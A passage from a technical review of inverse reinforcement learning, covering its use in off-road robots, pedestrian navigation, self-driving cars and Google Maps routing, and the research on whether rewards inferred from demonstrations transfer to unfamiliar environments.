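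Drivers also know different things at different times. If someone drives into a dead end before seeing that the way is blocked, then turns back, the recording seems to show a preference for a long detour. The researchers removed moments that fitted the rest of the same drive unusually badly, which slightly improved predictions on other drives.

The overhead maps were learned from example routes that people drew on the images. On a site of about 60 square kilometres, routes from the learned map differed from a team member's hand-drawn test routes 23% less than routes from a hand-tuned map did. On a smaller site, drawing the examples took 12 minutes, while preparing the hand-tuned map took an hour. The learned map's routes were again closer to the test routes, with a mismatch of 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the hand-tuned map, on a scale from 0 to 1.

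Crusher then drove two courses of about six kilometres, once with each kind of map. The researchers added up the cost of the ground it covered, using data from its onboard sensors and a cost function that was still tuned by hand at the time. With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly further, but its total cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. This is better evidence than a match with hand-drawn routes, because the score came from a separate system that engineers had already tested extensively. Crusher went on to drive more than 600 kilometres with learned overhead maps in trials monitored by the project's sponsor.

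Engineers had tuned Crusher's onboard cost function for over three years, making 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters. To train a replacement, operators drove Crusher by remote control for about three kilometres in total. The researchers then compared four cost functions on 295 stretches between waypoints, covering more than 150 kilometres.

| Onboard cost function | Average speed (m/s) | Average turning rate (degrees/s) | Emergency stops per stretch |
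|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 6.56 | 0.027 |
| Learned for the long-range planner | 3.34 | 4.96 | 0.054 |
| Learned for the local planner | 3.28 | 5.93 | 0.034 |
| Learned for the local planner, with adjusted examples | 3.39 | 5.08 | 0.030 |

The last version drove faster and turned less than the hand-tuned one, and the difference in emergency stops was not statistically significant. It therefore did at least as well, and it took a few hours of human effort instead of hundreds.

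The second row shows that learned costs are specific to a particular machine, as well as being evidence of what the driver prefers. Crusher's long-range planner ignores the limits on how the vehicle can move, while its local planner chooses among a few movements the vehicle can make. Costs learned for the long-range planner were too low to keep Crusher away from obstacles, and operators had to stop it twice as often. The drivers' preferences were the same in every version, but the right costs depended on which planner would use them.

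There is limited evidence on how well the method works in new places. In one demonstration, the researchers learned costs from a single route on a satellite image and obtained similar behaviour on three routes over terrain outside the training data. But for field tests, people usually spent an hour or two drawing new examples for the site. Operators recorded the onboard examples in various places and weather conditions, but Silver and colleagues don't report whether the 295 test stretches lay outside those places.

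### Moving among pedestrians

Unlike a bush, a pedestrian may step aside for a robot or stop to let it pass. One approach keeps the cost map and adds features for people, such as how dense the crowd is and how fast each person is walking. A person then steers the robot through a crowd, and IRL estimates from this demonstration how much extra distance is worth travelling to avoid a group. This approach still treats pedestrians as moving obstacles that don't react to the robot.

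In *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues model the entire trajectories people follow as they interact. They use a maximum entropy method to learn, from features of these trajectories, how probable each combination of people's movements is. A robot can use the model to predict how the people around it will move and plan its own path accordingly.

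People also make either-or choices, which an average describes badly. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and one of them moves half a metre left in 60% of such encounters and half a metre right in the rest. The average path is 10 centimetres left of the middle, which leads straight into the other person. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a mixture distribution, which gives a probability to each discrete choice, such as passing on the left or right, and describes how much people's paths vary once they have chosen.

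For a robot moving among people, a model of what they do may be more useful than a model of what they value. People can more easily avoid a robot that passes on the side they expect, whether they choose that side from preference or habit. But a habit may not carry over to a new place, so a robot trained in a building where people pass on the right would have to learn again in one where they pass on the left.

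### Driving on the Las Vegas Strip

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner built at the self-driving car company Motional. The researchers present it as the first learned planner to use IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. They trained it on about 556 hours of skilled human driving in the centre of Las Vegas, cut into 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds. They left out scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic at a suitable speed and distance.

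DriveIRL plans in three steps:

1. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 possible trajectories along the car's route. They range from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. A safety filter removes dangerous ones. It assumes that other vehicles brake hard, and checks that the car could follow the trajectory for one second, then brake firmly and still keep 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead.
3. A small neural network gives each remaining trajectory a score, and the car follows the best one.

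Only the scores come from IRL. The network learns them with the maximum entropy formula, applied only to the proposed trajectories. The normalising sum, which is hard to compute for a robot arm, therefore has at most about 150 terms here.

The human driver's exact trajectory is rarely among the proposals, so the researchers trained the network to favour the closest one that passed the safety filter. When they skipped the filter at this stage, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036. Someone who drives close behind another car may be watching the traffic further ahead, and a planner that copies the small gap without that information can crash.

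The main comparison used 3,000 test scenes. In each, the car drove for ten seconds while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. One baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, and the other kept a constant speed.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Average distance from human driver's path | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
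| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 2.20 | 0.815 |
| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 2.35 | 0.830 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 4.48 | 0.898 |
| Constant speed | 0.161 | 0.166 | 3.96 | 0.992 |

DriveIRL stayed about twice as close to the human driver's path as the standard formula did, measured in metres with an added penalty for pointing in a different direction. Its advantage in safety was small without the filter, and its ride scored lower for comfort. The simulation is unfair to all the planners, because a recorded car will hit the planner's car from behind if the planner's car goes more slowly than the human did.

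On the Strip, a trained operator in the car took over at construction sites, bus stops and for emergency vehicles. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. These distances are too short to show that the filter helped. Even if the filter had no effect and the car still averaged two such interventions per 8.8 miles, it would complete 6.9 miles without one about one time in five.

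The tests show that a car with an inferred reward can handle heavy traffic and sudden cut-ins for several miles. Phan-Minh and colleagues collected the training data in the same city, so the tests don't show whether the reward works elsewhere.

### Two hundred million road segments

The largest of these studies, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), extends the approach of the Pittsburgh taxi study to most of the world. Its model covers 200 million road segments, roughly 600 times as many as in Pittsburgh. The researchers trained it on 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation mode and kept another 10 million for validation. The average car trip in the data was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 segments.

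The reward has two parts. A neural network computes one from properties such as predicted travel time, surface, speed limit and type of road. The other is a separate number for each permitted move from one segment to the next. Together they have 360 million parameters, so the reward is not the short description that Ng and Russell had in mind, but it is still far shorter than a policy. The same reward works for every destination, while a full policy would need an entry for every pair of segment and destination, about 40 million billion in all, because the best turn depends on the destination.

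Training was the hard part because maximum entropy IRL sums over every possible path to a destination and repeats the sum each time the reward changes. The researchers reduced the computation in several ways.

The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each at the same time. They also merged each road segment that had only one exit with the next segment, since the driver has no choice to make there. They split junctions with many exits into several smaller ones, because the computer would otherwise reserve as much memory for every junction as for the largest. Merging and splitting made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.

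Their new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, uses the slow probabilistic model only for the next few decisions. With a horizon of ten, it allows for imperfect choices on the next ten segments and then assumes that the driver takes the best route from there, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find quickly. An unlimited horizon gives maximum entropy IRL, a horizon of one gives the choice rule of Bayesian IRL, and a horizon of zero gives maximum margin planning. A horizon of ten was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing all the nearby options and approximating the rest.

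The limited horizon also avoids a mathematical problem with loops. Suppose every segment leads to two others, and driving along a segment has a reward of −0.5. Each extra segment doubles the number of paths but multiplies the weight of each path, exp(reward), by 0.61. The total weight therefore grows by a factor of 1.21 with every segment, and the sum over all paths is infinite. The sum is finite only if the reward per segment is below −0.69. During training, some rewards came too close to zero, and the ordinary maximum entropy method became unstable.

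Even so, training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many processors. Using the trained model takes little computation, because Google can compute the reward of every move once, store it in a database and answer each request with a fast route search. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

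### What does a 16–24% improvement measure?

The researchers report a 16–24% improvement in route quality at a global scale, where quality is the share of trips for which the recommended route is exactly the one the person took. They compare their method with choosing the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table also gives the overlap, the number of connections the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

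| Trips and method | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cars worldwide, fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Cars worldwide, fastest with penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Cars worldwide, inferred reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Two-wheelers in nine urban areas, fastest route | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| Two-wheelers in nine urban areas, fastest with penalties | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| Two-wheelers in nine urban areas, inferred reward | 55.6% | 75.9% |

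For cars, exact matches rose by just under 7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 16%. The 24% increase is for mopeds and scooters, and covers only the regions where two-wheeler data were available. Measured by overlap, the relative gains are only about 4% for cars and 6% for two-wheelers. Exact matching is a strict test, since two routes of 100 connections that differ in two of them overlap by 96% but don't count as a match.

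Neither measure shows whether people arrived sooner or preferred the new routes. No method could reach 100%, since different people take different routes between the same two places. The demonstrators had also turned on navigation, so some were probably following the app's suggestions instead of choosing for themselves.

Most of the gain came from using a more flexible reward, and little came from the choice among the probabilistic algorithms. In the nine urban areas, the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of car trips. The new algorithm raised this to 45.5% with a weighted sum of features, 46.3% with a neural network, 49.3% with a separate number for each move, and 50.3% with the network and the separate numbers combined. With that combined reward, maximum entropy IRL reached 50.1% and a version of Bayesian IRL reached 49.9%. Maximum margin planning, which assumes that drivers are more consistent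 than they are, did clearly worse at 46.8%.

The separate numbers often correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive adjustment for that stretch because people kept driving through. In Spokane, it learned a large negative adjustment for a road blocked by posts. These corrections improve the recommendations, but they also mean that part of what the method records as preference is drivers' knowledge of road conditions missing from the map.

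Such numbers are no use on a road where nobody has driven, because each applies to one particular move. The researchers tested the model on trips from earlier or later dates in the same places, so the main results show how well it predicts new trips on familiar roads. One region's reward was less accurate in other regions. The researchers attribute this to local preferences, although the quality of the map data may also differ between regions.

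### Inferring a reward or copying the driver

In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described the Google Maps study as the largest published real-world application of IRL they knew of. The study, from 2023, was also the most recent example in Bajgar and colleagues' list of successful uses of IRL in robotics, route planning and driving. Their list was only a set of examples in an introduction, so it can't establish how much of the work in 2025 and 2026 relies on inferring a reward and how much on copying behaviour directly. Still, the lack of newer examples may mean that fewer recent navigation systems infer a reward.

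Researchers have long trained self-driving cars to copy human drivers directly. Phan-Minh and colleagues trace this approach from ALVINN, the network that steered a van in the late 1980s, to a 2016 system that used camera images to keep a car in its lane. Developers of later systems altered the training data so that the car would learn to recover from small errors. A system tested in San Francisco in 2021 combined a learned planner with a hand-designed fallback layer, much as DriveIRL combines its scores with a safety filter.

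DriveIRL also shows how similar the two approaches can be. Its network learns to pick, from about a hundred proposed trajectories, the one closest to what the human did. This is a classification task, like choosing the right label for a photograph. The Google researchers note that their problem has the same form, except that the number of possible routes is infinite. The practical difference is that, after training, a planner can use Google's reward with any destination, while DriveIRL's scores only rank trajectories that another program has proposed.

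Bajgar and colleagues instead criticize the real-world systems for generally learning only one reward, rather than a posterior over rewards. An off-road planner with a single cost map therefore treats its cost estimate for rarely seen ground, which may be little more than a guess, the same as its estimate for familiar ground.

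## Does an inferred reward carry over to unfamiliar situations?

The main hope behind IRL is that an inferred reward still applies in situations nobody has demonstrated. Most field tests of navigation systems provide little evidence for this because they took place on the same kind of terrain, or in the same city, as the demonstrations.

A situation can be unfamiliar in different ways. The state may be new, as when a robot starts in a corner of the kitchen that no demonstration reached, although everything there works as before. The dynamics may change, as when somebody lays a different rug or one of the robot's wheels breaks. Or the robot may meet something, such as a sleeping dog, with a feature that never occurred in the demonstrations. Most of the theory concerns new dynamics, and the example of the two rooms shows what can go wrong.

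### Swapping the buttons

The demonstrator in the two rooms presses "go" on the left and "stay" on the right, because each step is worth 1 in the right room and 0 in the left. A shaped version of this reward, which gives 0 for the two button presses the demonstrator makes and −0.9 for the other two, fits the behaviour just as well.

Suppose an electrician swaps a robot's wires, so that "go" now keeps it where it is and "stay" moves it to the other room. The robot knows about the new wiring, and its reward depends on which room it is in. If it starts in the room on the left, it presses "stay" once to reach the room on the right and then presses "go" forever. It earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the most possible from that starting point.

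A robot with the shaped reward also has a model of the new wiring and plans just as well. In the left room it presses "go", because that carries no penalty, so it stays on the left forever and earns 0. If it starts on the right, it presses "stay", leaves the room and earns 1 instead of 10. A behavioural clone would press the same buttons, so inferring a reward has not helped this robot, even though the reward explains every demonstration.

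The shaped reward fails because it rewards pressing particular buttons, and the value of pressing a button depends on the wiring. Any reward that depends only on the room, with r_right above r_left, leads to the best policy however the buttons are wired. An observer can't tell from the demonstrations which of the two rewards is correct.

### What occasional mistakes reveal

A perfectly rational demonstrator never shows how bad the rejected actions are. A soft-optimal demonstrator sometimes takes them, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what an observer can learn from this. They assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the probability of every action in every state, and the amount of randomness λ in the demonstrator's choices. The rewards that fit are then

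r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any list of numbers, one for each state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v is the soft value function for that reward.

With a perfectly rational demonstrator, both the potential shaping and the loss from each mistake were unknown. Here we can infer the loss from how often the demonstrator makes each mistake, so only the potential shaping remains unknown.

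In the two rooms, a soft-optimal demonstrator with λ = 1 heads for the right room 71% of the time, whichever room it is in. Setting v to 0 in both rooms gives a reward of −0.34 for each button press that leads right and −1.24 for each one that leads left. This is the shaped reward with 0.34 subtracted from every entry. Setting v to 12.41 on the left and 13.41 on the right gives the true reward. The demonstrator's behaviour is equally consistent with both choices of v.

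Two rooms with two buttons each have four unknown reward numbers, one per button. The demonstrator's behaviour gives only one independent frequency per room, because the probabilities of the two buttons add up to 1, so two of the four numbers remain undetermined. In general, one number per state remains undetermined, however many actions there are.

If the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the room, the ambiguity in this example disappears. The odds of heading right are e^0.9, and dividing 0.9 by the discount factor gives a reward difference of 1 between the rooms. The same assumption solves the attic problem, which could not be solved with a perfectly rational demonstrator. Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator with three rooms to choose from presses "left" 10% of the time and "attic" 5% of the time. The left room's reward is then higher than the attic's by ln 2 / 0.9, or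 about 0.77. A robot therefore has a reason to choose the left room if the right one is locked.

### Watching the same demonstrator in a second environment

Even if the reward may depend on more than the state, an observer can remove the ambiguity by watching the demonstrator, or another one with the same reward, act under different dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. In a task that never ends, this constant doesn't affect any decision.

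In the two rooms, the swapped wiring can serve as the second environment. A demonstrator with the true reward still heads for the right room 71% of the time, now by pressing "stay" in the left room. With the shaped reward, it would do so only 29% of the time. A few dozen button presses are enough to reject the shaped reward.

After the first environment, every remaining wrong reward equals the true one plus an adjustment w(s) − γE[w(s′)], where w assigns a number to each state and the expectation is taken under the first environment's dynamics. A wrong reward also fits the behavior in the second environment only if the same adjustment equals w̃(s) − γ̃E[w̃(s′)] for some w̃, with the second environment's dynamics and discount factor. The two environments are "sufficiently different" if these expressions can be equal for every state and action only when at least one of w and w̃ is constant.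 Observing people with different discount factors can also meet this condition, even if the dynamics are the same.

Some noticeable changes don't distinguish a wrong reward from the true one. Replacing the kitchen rug changes how often crossing it ends in a spill, but going round it still always leads to the hall. A reward that subtracts 9 for choosing to go round and adds 10 for being in the hall predicts the same behaviour as the true reward with either rug, because 10 one step later is worth 9 now. If the new rug later slides about, so that crossing it sometimes ends in the hall, a robot with this reward gets the 10 on those crossings without losing the 9.

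### How different is different enough?

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's probabilities exactly. Any real estimate has some error, so two environments can pass the test and still be useless in practice. Suppose the second environment has the original wiring, except that each button does the opposite of what it should one time in a hundred. The two environments pass, so in theory they determine the reward. But the demonstrator presses the button for the right room 70.7% of the time under the true reward, and would press it 71.1% of the time under the shaped reward. An observer would need about 60,000 button presses to tell these apart with reasonable confidence.

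*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with a worse outcome. It has two states and two actions, and only one state carries a reward. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on where the agent goes. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. The pair of environments passes the exact test, but the demonstrators behave almost at random in both, so a reward with the wrong sign fits their behavior nearly as well as the true one.

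In a third environment, a robot in the good state can stay or leave, and both actions return it to the good state from the other one. A robot that maximises the reversed reward leaves whenever it can. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the good state, it earns about 5.3, while a robot that stays earns 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that an observer can't detect in it. For two environments, these sets are like two lines that cross at the true reward. Errors in the data widen each line into a narrow band, and the observer knows only that the reward lies where the bands overlap. This overlap is small if the lines cross at a right angle, but it stretches far from the true reward if they are nearly parallel.

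| Angle between the lines | Greatest distance from the true reward, in half-widths of the band |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.4 |
| 10° | 11 |
| 1° | 115 |

With more than two states, the sets have more dimensions and there are several such angles, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero, because no environment reveals whether somebody has added a constant to every reward. The second-smallest sets the guarantee. Suppose each demonstrator comes within ε̂ of the best possible return under the inferred reward. A robot that plans with this reward in any environment then loses at most

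ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the second-smallest angle, and η and σ depend on the decision problem and on how random the demonstrators are. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large.

The constants make this guarantee very weak in practice. For two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and the usual entropy with λ = 1, the bound on ε is more than 10¹⁶ times ε̂. The bound weakens further as the demonstrators become more consistent, because they make fewer informative mistakes. It covers the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether it can be improved.

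They also prove that a reward inferred in a single environment transfers approximately to dynamics that are close enough, as measured by the largest of the angles. This supports using IRL when a tyre is slightly worn or a rug is slightly thinner. It also means an engineer should look for demonstrations in environments that differ a lot from each other, then use the robot in one that resembles at least one of them.

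The researchers tested this on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one extra square. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward then came closer to the true one. It also transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions swapped. The algorithm received between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert, far more than anybody could collect from people.

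### A reward that depends only on states

When demonstrations from a second environment aren't available, the alternative is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, builds this assumption into a method that works with neural networks and unknown dynamics. Like GAIL, adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's, but the classifier has a particular form:

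D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the robot's current policy, and g and h are neural networks. The classifier's output should be high for the demonstrator's behavior. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy. At the end, the engineer keeps g as the reward and discards h.

Without the split into g and h, training would end with f equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which in the two rooms is the shaped reward. With the split, h can represent the shaping, so g doesn't have to. For example, f = −0.34 for "go" on the left. If h is 12.41 on the left and 13.41 on the right, g is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The researchers prove that g ends up as the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and each action in a given state always has the same outcome.

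They also require a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A robot that has to move to a neighbouring square of a chequered floor at every step violates this requirement, because all its possible next squares have the same colour. An algorithm could then add a large reward to every black square and an equal penalty to every white one. The robot's behaviour would not change, because it has to alternate between the colours anyway. But if it were later allowed to stand still, it might stop on a black square and stay there. Letting the demonstrator stand still during training would have prevented this.

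The researchers first tested adversarial IRL on small random problems with 16 states. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward and led to the best policy under new dynamics. The version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour under those dynamics.

Two harder tests used simulated bodies. In one, an agent in a maze had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The adversarial IRL methods used the reward they had inferred to train a new policy in the changed environment, while the GAIL policy received no further training. In the table, the two maze scores for adversarial IRL come from Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)*, an online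 list of benchmark results, and one of the ant scores comes from its companion list, *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*.

| Method | Changed maze | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, moved unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

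In the maze, the reward that depended only on states worked almost as well as the true reward. The reward that depended on both states and actions did no better than the unchanged policy, as the button swap would suggest. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. It scored only about 40% as much as with the true reward, but no other method got it to move forwards at all.

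These tests didn't include a behavioural clone, and the unchanged GAIL policy is a limited substitute because it wasn't trained further with the disabled legs. This is partly fair, since a policy alone doesn't supply a reward for further training. But the comparison shows the combined effect of a reward and more training, and a real robot may not get that training.

A reward restricted to states also can't penalize a particular action, such as a violent movement. On the simulated half-cheetah, a running task without transfer, the restricted version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. An engineer who expects no change in the dynamics would do better without the restriction on that task.

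### Choosing where to demonstrate

Changing the environment is usually easier than getting an expert demonstration. A robotics laboratory can add weight to an object or change the friction of a surface, but somebody then has to demonstrate the task again. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which of the available environments the expert should demonstrate in next.

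The algorithm assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, it estimates how much a demonstration there would reveal about each combination of weights. It then compares this with what earlier demonstrations have revealed and picks the environment with the largest relative gain.

Suppose earlier demonstrations have provided 100 units of information about one weight and 2 about another. A demonstration in environment A would add 10 units about the first weight and none about the second. One in environment B would add half a unit about the first and one unit about the second. The largest relative gain is 10/100 = 0.1 in A and 1/2 = 0.5 in B, so the algorithm chooses B, even though A would provide more information in total.

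The method has two phases:

1. Ask for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, and estimate the reward after this warm-up.
2. Use the estimate to calculate the relative gains, ask for demonstrations in the environment with the largest gain, estimate the reward again and repeat.

The proof requires the warm-up because the gains depend on the true reward, so a poor early estimate could send the algorithm to the wrong environments. After n rounds, the robot's loss in the worst of the available environments is at most of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Once the warm-up is over, this rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments, whereas the researchers' guarantee for simply taking turns among them gets worse with every redundant environment.

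For environments outside the list, the bound has a second term that no number of demonstrations can reduce. It covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the available environments reveal. If every available kitchen has the same hall, planning the demonstrations better won't show how much reward the hall contributes.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each algorithm received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments. They then measured the robot's loss in the worst of 1,000 environments not on the list. They used two kinds of list. The environments on the first kind all differed from each other about equally, while the second kind mixed similar and very different ones. The table shows the losses multiplied by 100.

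| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Behavioural cloning did better than IRL on both kinds of list when each method learned from a single environment. This result counts against the claim that a reward is the most transferable description of a task. The IRL method allowed a separate reward for each state and action, so it was subject to the same ambiguity as the button swap. Planning with a wrong reward can do more harm in a new environment than repeating the expert's actions.

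Using demonstrations from several environments reversed the result on the evenly varied list, where IRL's loss fell to about a fifth of the clone's. On the unevenly varied list, taking turns was barely better than cloning, and only the active methods clearly did better. When the environments all gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well.

The largest saving came in a maze with 49 squares and three possible goals, where the algorithm could choose among 100 layouts. Without the warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100, but the theorem doesn't cover this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

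The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same. A person choosing demonstrations would probably never have asked for one in an unsolvable maze.

All the experts in these tests were programs that followed the assumed choice rule, and the problems were small enough for exact calculation. A person in an unsolvable maze may get annoyed or give up, and their recorded moves would then reflect something other than indifference between squares. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to neural-network rewards by treating the network's last layer as the weighted sum, but they have not tested this.

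### Averaging over every reward that fits

Often an engineer has demonstrations from one environment, cannot collect more, and has no good reason to assume that the reward depends only on states. For such cases, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose planning with the centroid of the feasible reward set, which is the average of all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the best policy for this average reward also has the smallest average loss over the set.

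The feasible set is infinitely large, so the average depends on where one cuts it off. Lazzati and Metelli show that a natural choice, limiting every reward to between −1 and 1, makes some demonstrated policies more probable than others before anyone has seen any data. They instead limit the values and the losses from mistakes, which treats all policies equally in the original environment.

With this choice, the average reward, or centroid, has a simple form. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, the shaping part of the reward is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. The penalties for mistakes lie anywhere between zero and the limit, so they average to half the limit. In each state the demonstrator visits, the rescaled centroid gives 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other. For a soft-optimal demonstrator who can reach every state, the centroid gives each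 action the logarithm of its probability.

In the two rooms, both formulas give the shaped reward, apart from a change of scale and a constant, so a robot that uses the centroid fails the button swap in the same way. Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a ten-by-ten grid, where the change made the arrow actions move the agent in the opposite direction. They observed that the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrated actions, much like a policy designed to mimic the demonstrator's behaviour as closely as the new dynamics allow.

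Averaging is sensible when there is no further information, but the result is close to behavioural cloning. The main difference is that the robot plans. In a state the demonstrator never visited, the estimated centroid gives every action the same small reward, 0.2 if there are five actions. Repeating the demonstrator's action in a familiar state earns 1, so the robot has a reason to return to familiar states, which a clone lacks. To transfer the demonstrator's goal rather than its actions, the robot needs additional data or assumptions about the form of the reward.

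### Familiar dynamics, unfamiliar states

Even if the dynamics stay the same, a reward may be uninformative away from the demonstrations. Suppose four recordings show an agent walking to the middle of a room from different sides. A useful reward would rise steadily towards the middle from everywhere. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that maximum entropy methods, including adversarial IRL, gave high rewards only close to the four recorded paths. A robot that starts elsewhere gets no indication of which way to go. These methods learn to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's, and a reward that singles out the recorded paths does this well.

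Their method judges a candidate reward by the policy it produces:

1. Let the robot act, and improve its policy by one step under the current reward.
2. Compare the new policy's actions with the expert's in the recorded states.
3. Work backwards through the policy improvement to find how changing the reward would have brought the actions closer to the expert's, and change it that way.
4. Repeat with the new reward.

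The robot passes through many unrecorded states in the first step, so the policy can improve only if the reward is useful in those states too. Szot and colleagues report that their method succeeded more than twice as often as earlier IRL methods in difficult tests with new starting points and goals. They also report that policies trained on their rewards generalised more than twice as well as behavioural clones. These results are more favourable to IRL than the single-environment comparison by Villin and colleagues. That fits the theory, because a reward inferred under one set of dynamics is more reliable when those dynamics stay the same.

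Still, an algorithm has no evidence about the demonstrator's preferences in states that the demonstrations never reached. The network extends the reward from similar states, which is right only if the differences don't affect those preferences. In the example, the middle of the room is the goal wherever the agent starts, but if an unvisited corner has a wet floor, the smooth reward will lead the agent straight through it.

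### Features nobody has shown

A feature that was always absent presents a different problem, because the existing recordings contain no information about its weight. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for rewards that an engineer has written by hand. In its example, a robot has to reach a target across dirt paths and grass. The engineer writes a reward that favours the dirt and tests it on maps of such terrain. The robot is then sent somewhere with lava, which the engineer never thought of. The written reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may take a short cut through the lava.

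Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. It assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w stands for the true weights and w̃ for the written ones, the probability of writing w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × return under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment),

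where β measures how good the engineer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights, as in Bayesian IRL.

The training maps have no lava, so the weight of lava doesn't affect the return on them. Every value of that weight is equally compatible with what the engineer wrote, and its posterior is the same as its prior. The weights of dirt and grass do affect the return, so their posteriors are narrower. The robot can use these differences to decide which parts of the written reward to rely on. The same reasoning applies to demonstrations, since a person who never meets lava can't show whether they dislike it.

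Even with this uncertainty, a robot that plans for the average reward can still take a dangerous route. Suppose the direct route takes four steps across lava and the detour takes seven, each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the robot assigns equal probability to crossing the lava being worth −10, 0 or 10. On average, the direct route is worth −4 and the detour −7, so the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of a sample of plausible rewards. If the sample includes the −10 case, the direct route is worth −14, and the robot takes the detour. In their small simulated tests, this kind of planning reduced the harm from features the engineer had overlooked.

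Caution is wasteful when the new feature is harmless. If the unfamiliar surface is a wooden deck, the robot takes three unnecessary steps each time. If it is something the engineer would like, the robot never learns that. A household robot meets new objects every day, and one that avoids them all would be of little use. Lazzati and Metelli similarly object that planning for the worst reward in the feasible set is potentially too conservative, as well as hard to compute.

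In the tests of QVIRL on random grids, caution lowered the average return without clearly helping in the worst cases. But every feature in those grids also appeared in the demonstrations, so there was less to protect against than there is with lava. The benefit of caution depends on how bad an unknown feature might be, and the robot has to take that estimate from its prior.

Caution also works only if the robot detects that something is new. A robot whose features include "lava" can detect that this feature was always zero before. If a robot's camera software instead sorts all ground into "dirt" and "grass", it may label lava as reddish dirt, and the robot's posterior will then have little uncertainty about the reward for a surface that nobody has evaluated.

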